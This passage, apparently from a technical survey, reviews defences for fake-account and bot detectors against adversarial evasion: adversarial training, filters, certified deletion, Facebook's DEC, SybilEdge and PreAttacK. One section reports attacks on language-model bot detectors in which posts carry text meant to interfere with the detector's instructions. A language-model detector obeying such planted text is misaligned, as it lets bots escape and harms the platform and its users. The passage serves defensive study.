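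ROBAD's lead also depends on its size. With two encoder layers instead of one, its F1 on Yelp without an attack was 0.659, below the 0.683 of TIES. The paper attributes this to overfitting on small datasets. A platform with millions of labelled accounts could probably use a larger model, but it would have to retune the number of layers and the contrastive weight. It should also craft new attacks against the finished model, a test missing from the published experiments.

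### Attacks that training did not cover

A model that resists the attack it trained on may still fail against another. Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, using models that predict the type and time of the next event. Their data included a health dataset and activity on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. They trained models against PGD, a standard gradient attack, then tried their own attack, PERMTPP, which reorders events and shifts their times. The table gives the percentage of event types that the model predicted correctly.

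| Data | Attack | No defence | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | None | 43.7 | 46.3 |
| Taobao | PGD, white-box | 18.4 | 42.0 |
| Taobao | PERMTPP, black-box | 16.0 | 41.5 |
| Taobao | PERMTPP, white-box | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| Health | None | 63.7 | 64.4 |
| Health | PGD, white-box | 63.6 | 64.4 |
| Health | PERMTPP, black-box | 61.7 | 49.8 |
| Health | PERMTPP, white-box | 42.6 | 40.8 |

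On Taobao, the training also protected the model against the black-box version of PERMTPP, but the white-box version cut its accuracy to less than half. On the health data, training against PGD made the model easier to fool with PERMTPP. PGD had hardly any effect on the undefended model there, so its examples probably taught the model little about real weaknesses. Operators of fake accounts couldn't reorder a platform's stored log, but the same problem could arise if a team trained a detector only on PETGEN's posts and the operators then used a different generator.

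In *FraudBench* (2026), a fraud benchmark with four public financial datasets, adversarial training was the strongest of the defences tested. A simple check that rejects inputs with statistically extreme values was unreliable. However, the benchmark's attacks change the features of a case, whereas a fake-account detector has to withstand events added to a sequence.

*Graph—Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (Komarov, 2026) presents a model that combines a payment graph with transaction sequences, as a platform might combine TIES with its social graph. During training, small gradient steps alter amounts, times and other features. Under the strongest attack, the model's accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 76.4% for a rival model. But only 4.8% of the transactions in the dataset are fraudulent, so a model that never flagged anything would be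 about 95% accurate. Komarov writes that adversarial training lowers accuracy by 0.8 points when there is no attack, but the results table shows a gain of 0.8 points.

### Detecting crafted sequences

A platform can also keep its main model unchanged and train a second one to recognise attacked sequences. Fursov and colleagues trained a recurrent network on equal numbers of original and attacked payment histories, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

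| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Departure | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appends payments, gradient | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Appends payments, language model | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| Replaces payments, gradient | 0.493 | 0.946 | 0.800 | 0.953 |
| Replaces payments, language model | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.661 | 0.422 |

The detector found nearly all the appended payments. It did no better than guessing on the language model's replacements in two datasets, and only moderately better in the other two.

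The gradient attack's additions stand out because it repeatedly adds the few payment types that move the score most, whether or not they suit the customer. Perplexity measures how unlikely a sequence is under a language model, so lower values mean a more plausible sequence. On Age 1, perplexity was 17.8 for histories after the gradient attack appended payments and 4.3 after the language model replaced some. The language model fills each gap with a payment that is likely at that position, and 80% of its replacements were in categories the customer already used. The detector could not distinguish the altered histories from real ones, even though the language model replaced about 13 of a customer's 86 payments on average.

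The position of the added events probably matters too. The language model's appended payments, with a perplexity of 6.0, were less typical than its replacements, but they also always came at the end of the history, so the detector could learn their position. If an operator keeps using the account, the new activity pushes the crafted events further back. A platform should therefore train and test the detector on sequences in which ordinary activity follows the added events.

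A detector with high accuracy on balanced data can also raise many false alarms in use. If the detector with an accuracy of 0.991 made errors equally often on both kinds of history, and one account in a thousand contained crafted events, only about one alert in ten would be correct. Such a detector might help decide which accounts to review, but it could not justify automatic bans.

### Removing added events

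A filter can try to remove the cover activity from a sequence so that the detector judges only the abuse. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with Android apps, whose sequences consist of calls to the operating system. The method first searches clean data for short runs of calls, or "behaviour units", that best separate malicious apps from harmless ones. The filter then looks for these units in each new sequence, allowing other calls in between, and removes every call that isn't part of a complete unit. A transformer classifies what is left.

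On a social network, one unit might be a friend request, its acceptance and a message with a link. If an operator put likes between these steps, the filter would remove the likes and restore the original run.

Zhan and colleagues inserted harmless-looking calls from a text-style generator into malicious sequences. F1 at three injection rates was:

| Defence | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LSTM) | 0.961 | 0.883 | 0.753 |
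| Merging similar calls | 0.964 | 0.895 | 0.826 |
| Replacing the input with a similar generated sequence | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.826 |
| Adversarial training | 0.964 | 0.914 | 0.850 |
| Counting critical calls | 0.933 | 0.922 | 0.911 |
| Behaviour units | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.923 |

The filter resisted the attack better than adversarial training did when the attacker inserted many calls. But a much simpler model that only counts critical calls scored within 0.012 of it at the highest insertion rate. Much of the protection may therefore come from ignoring irrelevant events rather than from the transformer. The attack wasn't designed to beat the filter, and an attacker who knew the units could insert complete harmless ones, which the filter would keep.

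*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which participants tried to fool or protect models that predict credit default. An attack could change up to ten of a customer's transactions. With full access to the original network, the best attackers cut its area under the ROC curve from 0.69 to about 0.25. When attackers faced other teams' unknown models, the area fell by only about 0.05 on average.

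After the contest, Zaytsev and colleagues tested several of the models against attacks designed on particular targets:

| Model | No attack | Attack on the recurrent network | Attack on one boosted-tree model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.704 | 0.396 | 0.692 |
| Network averaged over nine random samples | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| One boosted-tree model | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.378 |
| Five boosted-tree models | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.535 |
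| Boosted trees with a filter | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.716 |

Boosted trees combine many small decision trees. Here they use about 400 summary features. The filter, another boosted-tree model, removes individual transactions that look like an attacker's work. Its result is encouraging but incomplete, because the filter had trained on several of the attacks and none of the attacks in the comparison was designed against the filtered model.

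The second model in the table is simpler and averages its predictions over nine random samples, each with 90% of the customer's transactions. A gradient-based attack aimed directly at this model lowered its score only to 0.698. The defence was less effective on another bank dataset, where five changes designed on the original network lowered the score from 0.764 to 0.593. Customers in that dataset had 100 transactions on average, while those in the first had at least 300 each.

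### Certified guarantees

Certified defences, a stronger version of random sampling, come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, even a new one, can change the label. They exist for sequence classifiers in general, but nobody appears to have published a test of them on account activity.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of a sequence, deleting each event in each copy with probability p. An ordinary classifier labels every copy. Let μ be the share of copies it labels fake, and suppose the platform flags the account if μ is at least ν.

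Now the operator appends k events. With probability pᵏ, a thinned copy loses all of them, and what remains is just a thinned copy of the original sequence. The share of "fake" labels after the attack is therefore at least pᵏμ. The account stays flagged as long as pᵏμ ≥ ν, which means

k ≤ log(ν/μ) / log p.

If p = 0.9, μ = 0.98 and ν = 0.5, the guarantee covers six added events, whatever they contain and however much the attacker knows about the model. If p = 0.5 instead, it covers none. With p = 0.9, a platform could cover 21 events by lowering ν to 0.1, but it would also flag more genuine accounts.

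High deletion rates severely weaken the guarantee for short histories. The median Yelp reviewer in the PETGEN data has nine reviews, so with p = 0.9, 39% of that reviewer's thinned copies would be empty. If the classifier labels an empty history genuine, μ can't exceed 0.61. The guarantee then covers at most one added review, and only if the classifier flags at least 91% of the non-empty copies.

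Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware files, which are far longer than activity sequences. Their classifier had a certified accuracy of 91% against changes to 128 bytes, meaning that it labelled 91% of files correctly with a guarantee that changing up to 128 bytes would not alter the label. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, this guarantee requires deleting at least 99.4% of the bytes. Deleting events at that rate would leave about three in a 512-event activity sequence.

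Later work has adapted the method to text. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words or parts of words, and its guarantees cover inserted words, which many earlier text certificates left out. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of long texts than of short ones. On four text datasets, including spam emails and Yelp reviews, this increased the average number of changes the guarantees covered by more than 50% and reduced ordinary accuracy by no more than two points. However, the classifiers judged single texts rather than an account's history. They also used 4,000 thinned copies to certify each text, which would take a lot of computation for billions of accounts but might be practical for a few disputed ones.

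The guarantee assumes that the old events stay the same. In a model with a fixed window, each added event also pushes an old one out. A related bound from the same research covers this case and still allows six additions in the example above. TIES is harder to certify because a new friendship can change the graph vector inside every event, and a certificate for appended events then no longer applies.

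The guarantee for Komarov's fraud model limits how often certain errors occur on data similar to the calibration set, but an attacker can deliberately produce data that isn't similar. Max pooling with non-negative weights gives a stronger guarantee against append attacks. It holds for any number of added events without using thinned copies, provided that later events can't change the vectors of earlier ones and the old events stay in the input.

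## Adding signals that are costly to fake

The defences described so far classify an account by events that its operator largely chose. A platform can also use evidence that the operator can't alter cheaply, such as how strangers respond to the account and what the accounts around it are like. The operator can still fake this evidence, but doing so may cost more than the account earns.

### Judging an account by its neighbours

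The best-documented example is Facebook's Deep Entity Classification (DEC). According to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook uses machine learning to detect fake accounts*, hand-written rules and other models block many fake accounts before they become active, and DEC looks for the ones they miss.

An operator decides how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. Xu and colleagues call the first number a direct feature and the second a deep feature. "Deep" here refers to distance in the social graph, which includes groups, photos, devices and internet addresses as well as people. One deep feature is the average age of the accounts a user has befriended. Others describe the accounts registered from the same internet address, which helps expose fakes created in batches.

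DEC summarises each property of the neighbours in several ways, including the mean, the variance and the 25th and 75th percentiles. It usually extends two steps out from the account and samples at most 50 neighbours for each feature. This produces more than 20,000 features.

Several summaries of one property, such as the average and the 25th percentile, are harder to manipulate than a single one. Suppose an operator connects a new account to 40 others from the same batch, all 30 days old, and wants to raise the average age of its friends' accounts to 1,000 days. If established users' accounts are 2,000 days old, 39 of these users have to accept a friend request. To raise the 25th percentile above 30 days, the account needs about 120 established friends. The operator could buy old accounts instead, but that costs money.

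DEC uses no direct features of the account. In one experiment, a spam model that included whether a user had posted a link relied mainly on that feature and flagged almost everyone who posted links. Spammers could also have evaded it by putting the link inside a picture.

### Many rough labels, then a few good ones

With 20,000 features, DEC needs far more labelled accounts than human reviewers can supply, so Xu and colleagues train it in two stages. The first uses rough labels from user reports, existing rules and known waves of attacks, which supply about 32 million examples of fake, compromised, spam and scam accounts. Another 260 million examples are accounts that Facebook had never acted against, which the team presumed to be harmless. Reviewers checked a sample of the rough labels and found that 90% to 95% were correct.

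A neural network learns to predict the four kinds of abuse from the deep features. Its last hidden layer reduces the features to 32 numbers. These serve the same purpose as an account embedding but describe the account's neighbourhood instead of its activity sequence. In the second stage, seven small decision trees learn to turn these numbers into a score, using 240,000 accounts that reviewers had labelled, half of them abusive.

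The test used 60,000 other accounts with human labels, again half of them abusive. All had already passed Facebook's checks at registration and login.

| Model | Area under the ROC curve | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct features only | 0.81 | Precision never reached 95% |
| DEC, first stage only | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| DEC, both stages | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The second stage barely changed the area under the curve but more than doubled recall at the chosen precision, which is strong evidence for adding a small set of good labels. The benefit of the deep features is less clear, since the direct-feature model was trained only on the 240,000 human labels and may have done worse partly because it had less data.

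DEC's 95% precision and 0.50 recall, on data where half the accounts were abusive, imply that it flagged 2.6% of the harmless accounts. If only 5% of accounts were abusive, precision at the same threshold would be about 50%.

### What the live figures show

In production, DEC's precision never fell below 0.97 during a month of measurement, based on human review of a random sample of the accounts it flagged. Facebook must therefore be using a much stricter threshold than the one in the table, so it also misses more abusive accounts.

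To measure what remained, reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users every day. On average, 3.8% were abusive. Xu and colleagues then added the accounts that only DEC had caught and estimated that the share would have been 5.2% without it, so DEC reduced the share by an estimated 27%. VentureBeat's *Facebook's DEC AI framework took down hundreds of millions of fake accounts* (2019) gives an earlier company estimate of 20%.

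The 3.8% is a solid measurement of the abuse that reviewers can recognise, since a month of such samples leaves little random error. The 5.2% was calculated without observing any period when DEC was off. The calculation assumes that the accounts DEC removed would otherwise have stayed, although other systems might have caught some of them later. It also assumes that operators would have created the same number of accounts without DEC. Because it counts every removal, it exaggerates DEC's effect if operators replace each banned account with a new one, but it understates the effect if DEC discourages operators from trying.

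A true before-and-after comparison would also have problems, because operators and other defences change at the same time. Facebook's public figures show no obvious drop. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks via Multi-Class Preferential Attachment* (Breuer, Tingley and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of fakes among active users at a steady 4% to 5% over several years. DEC may have offset a growing number of attacks, or operators may have made up for their losses.

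Xu and colleagues explain that a new detector may look better in a small randomised trial than after a full launch, because operators have little reason to adapt while it affects only a few of their accounts. Facebook gets a better measure of precision from a holdout group, in which it leaves some flagged accounts alone to see whether they go on to commit abuse. This exposes other users to harm, so Facebook doesn't use holdouts for every type of abuse.

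DEC's recall did not decline over the month, and Facebook had received no reports of operators adapting to it. Operators had adapted to some earlier systems within hours. This is encouraging, but a month is short, and a lack of reports is weaker evidence of resistance than a failed attack would be.

### Attacks on DEC that nobody has published

Xu and colleagues discuss several attacks without testing them. For example, an operator could control many of the deep features by creating a large group of fakes that befriend one another. A group with no outside friends would look suspicious, and if it had some, the fakes' friends of friends would include real people whom the operator doesn't control. This reasoning is plausible, but in the experiments on graph detectors, accounts with few connections were the easiest to hide. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that DEC has less information about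 accounts that are inactive or poorly connected.

Hijacked accounts are also hard to detect because they already have genuine friends. The published results combine all four kinds of abuse, so they don't show how many hijacked accounts DEC finds.

The argument against poisoning is weaker. Xu and colleagues say that the 30 million rough labels cover less than 2% of Facebook's accounts, so an operator would need thousands of fakes to get some into the training data. That figure leaves out the 260 million training examples presumed harmless, where an undetected fake would end up. If each example is a different account and Facebook has a little over two billion users, an undetected fake has roughly a one in ten chance of being included. Each example would still have very little influence on the model.

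### Using friend requests before there are friends

DEC needs neighbours, and a new account has hardly any. SybilEdge, the method that Breuer and colleagues tested with reversed labels in *Friend or Faux*, instead relies on friend requests and the responses to them. Its formula is easiest to read as odds, the probability that the account is fake divided by the probability that it is real:

odds = prior odds × Πⱼ (rⱼ^fake / rⱼ^real) × (qⱼ^fake / qⱼ^real).

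For each person j who receives a request, rⱼ is the probability that a sender of a given type (fake or real) would choose j, and qⱼ is the probability that j would respond to that type of sender as j did.

Suppose fakes are twice as likely as real users to send Ana a request, and she accepts 30% of requests from fakes and 60% of those from real users. If Ana declines Lena's request, the odds that Lena is fake rise by a factor of 2 × 0.7/0.4, or 3.5. If Ben and Chloe have the same history and also decline her requests, the combined factor is about 43. If the chance that Lena is fake was 5% at the start, it is 69% after the three declined requests.

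SybilEdge gives less weight to people with little history by moving their rates for fake and real senders closer together. An acceptance from someone who accepts every request provides no information, so an operator gains nothing from collecting such friends.

Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of Facebook data and tested it on users who joined in the following week. For those who had sent more than 15 requests, its area under the ROC curve was 0.91. Using only the responses gave 0.80, so the choice of recipients added a lot. The plain rejection rate generally gave less than 0.70. The labels came from Facebook's other classifiers, so any fake account those classifiers missed counted as real.

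Facebook describes SybilEdge as updating the probability after every request and response. But responses take time, and an accepted request already gives a fake account access to someone. The second method, PreAttacK, therefore ignores responses and uses the requests an account sends and receives. New fakes that eventually befriended a real person had sent a median of 16 requests before the first acceptance, or 29 if requests they received are included.

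PreAttacK assumes that new fakes choose people whom earlier fakes chose. The probability that a fake sends its next request to user v is

(α + F_v) / (α|V| + F),

where F_v is the number of requests v has received from fakes, F is the total number that fakes have sent, |V| is the number of existing users, and α is a small constant for people with no history. The same formula with counts for real senders gives the probability for a real user. PreAttacK treats incoming requests in the same way, and then combines all the probabilities as SybilEdge does.

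The Facebook test covered more than a million accounts that had joined in one week. PreAttacK's area under the ROC curve was above 0.75 after an account had sent two friend requests. It was about 0.9 after 20 requests, sent or received, a point that a typical fake reaches before it befriends a real user. A simpler version that used only each person's status as fake or real, and not who had contacted them before, did much worse.

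### What it would take to defeat them

An operator could try to contact people whom real users often choose and fakes rarely do, but identifying them requires data that only the platform has in full. Breuer and colleagues also suspect that such people may be less willing to accept requests from strangers.

The advantage also wears off with use. Suppose real users have sent 20 times as many requests as fakes overall, and one person has received 100 from real users and 1 from a fake. Leaving out α, a request to this person multiplies the odds that the sender is fake by 20 × 1/100, or 0.2, which makes the sender look much more genuine. Once Facebook has identified four more fakes that contacted the same person, the factor rises to 1 and the request no longer helps. An operator with thousands of accounts would therefore need a constant supply of new targets.

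Contacting people with almost no history also gives PreAttacK little information. An extended version, PreAttacK++, reduces this weakness by using the general rates at which fake and real users contact each group. It raised the area under the curve by 0.01 to 0.02. Creating many new accounts that send each other requests doesn't help an attacker, because PreAttacK ignores requests between new accounts.

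These are good reasons to expect resistance, but neither paper reports an attack designed against its own detector. Breuer and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing request recipients, from random selection to copying other fakes, and SybilEdge's detection was nearly perfect after about 20 requests per user. However, none of the simulated operators adjusted their choices to SybilEdge's scores. The evidence for PreAttacK's resistance is that Facebook had seen no response from operators. Both methods are designed for new accounts, so an operator can avoid them by buying or hijacking an old one.

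Both papers also omit precision at a working threshold. A detector with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9 might catch 70% of fakes and wrongly flag 10% of real newcomers. If 5% of newcomers were fake, almost three-quarters of the flagged accounts would be real. That level of precision could justify a temporary limit on friend requests, but not a ban.

### Detectors that read the posts

A platform can also give an account's whole posting history to a language model and ask whether the account is a bot. This uses more evidence than a single post, but text is among the easiest things for an operator to change. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, tested how much changing the text affects detection, using 1,000 bots and 1,000 genuine accounts from TwiBot-20. They used Llama, Gemma and Mistral, three small open models with 7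 to 8 billion parameters each. Mistral called almost every account human even without an attack, so only the Llama and Gemma results are informative.

The attacks fall into two classes. In the first, another language model rewrites the bot's posts to sound more like a genuine user's. This lowered average accuracy from 0.908 to 0.846 for Llama and from 0.893 to 0.605 for Gemma. In the second, the posts contain text meant to interfere with the detector's instructions. This lowered average accuracy to 0.488 for Llama and 0.466 for Gemma, relative drops of 46% and 48%.

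The 48% understates the damage. Half the accounts were genuine and the attack didn't change them, so the detector still classified most of them correctly. Gemma's recall on bots fell from 86.5% to an average of 1.3%, so it missed nearly every bot.

Orenstein and Birman's ensemble defence, LSABRE, first has several models vote on whether someone has manipulated the posts. If the vote indicates manipulation, LSABRE adds protective instructions before the final classification.

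| Condition | Accuracy | Recall on bots | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, average of Llama and Gemma | 0.900 | 92.9% | 12.9% |
| Attack, average of Llama and Gemma | 0.725 | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| LSABRE | 0.862 | 85.5% | 13.0% |

The figures in the second row match the average over the rewriting attacks alone, so they leave out the more damaging class. The paper doesn't break down LSABRE's result by attack, so it is unclear how well it handles each one. Llama alone, with no defence, averaged 0.846 under rewriting, only 0.016 below LSABRE. Much of the apparent improvement comes from comparing LSABRE with an average that includes the weaker Gemma.

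Orenstein and Birman call the attacks adaptive, but they designed none of them against the finished ensemble. They tested the individual defences only on the simplest kind of rewriting and the interfering text, then used the results to choose the ensemble's parts. LSABRE's false-positive rate is also too high for automatic bans. If 5% of accounts were bots, only about a quarter of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

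### Combining scores and timing bans

A platform with several detectors has to decide how to combine them. Suppose two detectors each catch half the fakes and wrongly flag 1% of genuine accounts, and their errors are independent. If the platform flags an account when either detector does, it catches 75% of fakes and wrongly flags about 2% of genuine accounts, and an attacker has to fool both detectors. If it requires both detectors to agree, it catches 25% of fakes and wrongly flags 0.01% of genuine accounts, and an attacker has to fool only one.

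Facebook's experiment with TIES and engineered features showed that a model trained to combine the two can be more accurate than either alone, but the experiment didn't include attacks. A model trained on ordinary accounts could give most of the weight to the sequence score because it is usually accurate, even though an operator can change it with little effort. DEC's link experiment shows how easily one signal can dominate in this way. The combining model should therefore also train on attacked accounts, with their sequences changed and their neighbourhoods unchanged.

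The timing of a ban affects what the operator learns. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) used controlled experiments on services that automate accounts to compare blocking, which the services could see, with removing the artificial actions later. The services can react differently to the two approaches. If a platform removes accounts in batches after a variable delay, an operator comparing two posting patterns can't easily tell which one caused the bans. The accounts can keep doing harm in the meantime, so delay makes more sense for fake likes than for scams.

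A milder option is to remove the activity and leave the account. Instagram (2018) announced that it would delete inauthentic likes, follows and comments from accounts that used outside apps to gain popularity. An honest user flagged by mistake then loses some likes instead of the whole account.

A detector can also limit feedback by making it less consistent. DEC draws a new random sample of neighbours each time it scores an account, mainly to save computation, but this should also make operators' small experiments harder to interpret. DEC also saves computation by checking accounts less often the longer they have been active, but this gives someone who buys an old account more time to use it.

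### Identity checks and the cost of mistakes

When DEC flags an account, Facebook lets the user complete a challenge or ask for a human review. Xu and colleagues don't report how many honest users fail the challenge or give up, or how many fake-account operators pass it, so its value is unknown. Reviewers' decisions on appeals also become training labels, so if an honest user never appeals, the mistake may go uncorrected in the data.

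If DEC had disabled 200 million accounts with a precision of 98%, four million of those decisions would have been wrong. SybilEdge's false positives included many real people who had sent large numbers of unwanted friend requests. Breuer and colleagues consider these detections potentially desirable, but a platform should limit how quickly such people can send requests rather than treat them as fake.

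Honest people may find it hard to correct evidence that is hard to fake. Someone who shares a device or an internet address with abusive accounts, for example in an internet café, can't change what the other users do. An attacker could also send friend requests from abusive accounts to make a victim's neighbourhood look suspicious. DEC ignores requests that the victim hasn't accepted, and Xu and colleagues argue that one bad connection isn't enough to get someone flagged, but they didn't test this.

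User reports are easier to abuse. Kayser-Bril's *The Insta-mafia* describes a Dutch teenager with over 20,000 Instagram followers who was regularly reported to Facebook, and whose account was once disabled after a report about impersonation. DEC uses reports only in the first training stage, and the human labels used later can partly correct for false reports.

Error rates may also differ between groups of users. Xu and colleagues removed age, gender and country as direct features. Operators often give fake accounts a young age, so a model that used age could penalise young people. They found no statistically significant differences between groups in their data, but warn that retraining could introduce some, so Facebook monitors false positives in particular groups.

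### How often to retrain

None of these studies compares retraining schedules for a fake-account detector. Facebook retrains DEC regularly, but Xu and colleagues decided against continuous updates because human labels arrive too slowly for such updates to help much. In the bank-fraud simulation, weekly retraining generally did no better or worse than retraining every two weeks. PreAttacK can respond faster without full retraining, since it only has to update its counts as Facebook identifies more fakes.

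A detector's accuracy can also change without retraining. Orenstein and Birman repeated their attack-free tests about six months later, and accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.849 for Llama and from 0.893 to 0.795 for Gemma. The accounts were the same, so new bot behaviour can't explain the drop. They suggest that updates to the models may have caused it. A platform that relies on a language model should therefore keep a fixed version and rerun a standard test before replacing it.

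Computing capacity and human review also limit the schedule. DEC used 0.7% of Facebook's processing capacity, but removing abusive accounts freed more than that. DEC also cut the human review needed to detect these accounts by 15% to 20%. A smaller platform might not offset the resources used so easily.

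## Judging whether a robustness result holds

A team can check most of the published scores for the defences described so far with simple arithmetic before adopting a method. Many of the scores come from small or artificial datasets, and mistakes are common enough to justify checking. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common mistakes in each. ROBAD and the PETGEN experiments are good examples because both papers give enough detail to check.

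### Comparing with a trivial rule

A rule that flags every account has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of fakes in the data. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p). Half of the 794 Wikipedia editors are vandals, which gives the rule an F1 of 0.667. On Yelp, 1,924 of the 3,940 reviewers are malicious, which gives 0.656.

TIES on Yelp, with a score of 0.686, was the only one of the four undefended detectors tested by He and colleagues in 2021 that beat this rule. The other three scored between 0.601 and 0.636. In the 2025 experiments, TIES scored 0.666 on Wikipedia, just below the rule, while ROBAD beat the rule by 0.034 on Wikipedia and 0.052 on Yelp.

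The 2021 comparison is uncertain because He and colleagues don't state which class their F1 refers to. If they averaged the F1 scores for malicious and genuine accounts, flagging everyone on Wikipedia would score only 0.333, and every detector would easily beat that. *ROBAD*'s published precision and recall rule out such an average. On balanced data, recall averaged over both classes equals accuracy, and for any detector better than chance, precision averaged the same way is at least as high as accuracy. ROBAD's precision is 0.615 and its recall is 0.820, so both must describe a single class, presumably the vandals.

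Precision and recall also make it possible to calculate how many genuine editors each detector flagged on Wikipedia, and its accuracy:

| Detector | Vandals flagged | Genuine editors flagged | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 50% |
| TIES | 65% | 29% | 0.666 | 68% |
| Mixup defence | 67% | 31% | 0.671 | 68% |
| Fine-tuning defence | 75% | 44% | 0.682 | 65% |
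| ROBAD | 82% | 51% | 0.701 | 65% |

ROBAD has the highest F1, but TIES, which has no defence, is slightly more accurate. F1 does not count the genuine editors a detector correctly leaves alone, so on balanced data a detector can raise it by flagging more people. Flagging more people may be reasonable if a missed vandal does far more harm than a false alarm. But TIES could also catch more vandals with a lower threshold, so a fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false-positive rate. On Yelp, ROBAD leads on both measures, with an accuracy of about 71% against 69% for TIES.

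A trivial rule can also use one or two features. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that a single yes/no question separated bots from people with 98% accuracy on a widely used Twitter dataset. A deep network that processed the text of the tweets was almost perfect on the same data, but this was only slightly better than the single question. One such question worked only because of how the dataset's creators had collected the accounts, some of which came from a study of tweets about natural disasters.

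Hays and colleagues also trained models on some datasets and tested them on others, because a simple rule might score high only because bots are easy to detect. The models did poorly, even when they had trained on every dataset but one. A team can run both tests in an afternoon. If a simple rule scores high and the model does poorly on other datasets, that suggests the model has learned how someone collected the data.

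### Restoring the real share of fakes

Most platforms have a far smaller share of fakes than the Wikipedia data. Estimating ROBAD's precision on such a platform requires the detector's false-positive rate. With a recall of 0.820, ROBAD flagged about 326 of the 397 vandals in the Wikipedia data. Its precision was 0.615, so it flagged about 529 editors in total. The other 203 or so were genuine, which gives a false-positive rate of 51% among the 397 genuine editors.

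If π is the real share of fakes, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If 5% of 10,000 accounts are fake, the detector flags 410 of the 500 fakes and about 4,880 of the 9,500 genuine accounts. Its precision is 410 out of about 5,290, or about 8%, which is only slightly better than the 5% expected from picking accounts at random.

This calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same on the new accounts and that the platform keeps the same threshold. The 5% is Meta's estimate for Facebook, and Wikipedia's share of vandals may be quite different. If the published precision and recall described genuine editors instead of vandals, the result would be about 12%. The same calculation gives 10% for TIES on Wikipedia and 12% for ROBAD on Yelp, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

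A platform could raise the threshold to flag fewer people. To reach 90% precision while still catching 82% of fakes, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, a hundredth of its current rate. The Wikipedia data couldn't confirm a rate this low because it includes only 397 genuine editors. Even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. Testing a detector for automatic bans takes tens of thousands of genuine accounts, even if few fakes are available.

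Arp and colleagues recommend examining the ROC curve only up to the highest false-positive rate a team could handle. The area under the whole curve includes thresholds no platform would choose, such as those at which the detector flags half of all users.

### Designing the attack after the defence

*ROBAD* uses the same kind of attack in training and testing, so the model's F1 of 0.695 under PETGEN on Wikipedia doesn't show how well it would resist an attack designed against it.

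In an adaptive attack, the attacker starts after the defence is complete, knows how it works, and is limited only by the threat model. Testing a defence this way is necessary, but the adaptive attack a paper reports may be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they attacked. The defences came from leading machine-learning conferences, and almost all had already withstood some adaptive attack. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences.

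None of those thirteen defences was a fake-account detector, but several of the techniques can be used against such detectors too. If a filter cleans the sequence before the model scores it, as in the behaviour-unit defence for Android apps, the attacker can calculate gradients as though the filter changed nothing, then check the result on the complete system. If the detector scores random samples of a sequence, the attacker can average the gradients over many samples. Tramèr and colleagues also used "feature adversaries", which imitate the internal representation of an input from another class. Against ROBAD, a tester could pick a genuine account and search for a post that moves the fake account's embedding as close as possible to the genuine account's.

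They also found that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, helps little if the training attack often fails to find a weakness. Combining it with some defences gave less robustness than using adversarial training alone. A tester should therefore measure how much the training attack harms an undefended model before trusting a model trained against it.

When several attacks are available, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests using the best one for each example. Suppose a copied post hides 30 of 100 flagged accounts and a generated post hides a different 30. Each attack succeeds 30% of the time, but an operator who always chose the right attack for each account would hide 60. A real operator who learns only which accounts are banned couldn't always choose correctly, so 60% is the worst case.

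### Counting only useful evasions

An attack rate counts every changed label, even if the account no longer serves its operator's purpose. On Yelp, PETGEN changed 35.8% of the labels that TIES had assigned correctly, and 70.8% of its posts had the same sentiment as the user's real review. If sentiment had no effect on whether a post fooled the detector, only about 25% of the attacks would have both changed the label and kept the intended sentiment. That lower rate is the relevant one for an operator who sells the added review itself.

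Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, measured the harm from fake reviews by their estimated effect on a business's revenue. Their formula, based on earlier research on Yelp, is

effect = 0.035 × ΔR + 0.036 × ΔE.

ΔR is the change in the business's average rating after the detector has removed the spam it finds. ΔE is the change in its average rating from "elite" reviewers, whom Yelp recognises for frequent, good reviews. If 50 new accounts raise a restaurant's overall average by 0.4 stars, the effect is 0.014, or 1.4% of baseline revenue. If three elite accounts raise the overall average by only 0.1 stars but the elite average by 0.5, the effect is 2.15%. A detector that catches all 50 new accounts but misses the three elite ones has a recall of 94%, even though it misses the attack with the larger effect on revenue.

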